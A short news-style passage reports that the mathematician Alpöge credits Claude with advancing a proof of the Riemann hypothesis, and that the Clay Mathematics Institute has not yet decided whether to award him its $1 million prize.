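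Even when a challenge has a fixed goal, people can disagree about who reached it. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 2000. Alpöge says that he directed Claude towards a promising approach, and that it then made advances beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics. The institute hasn't decided whether to give him the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its* (2026).
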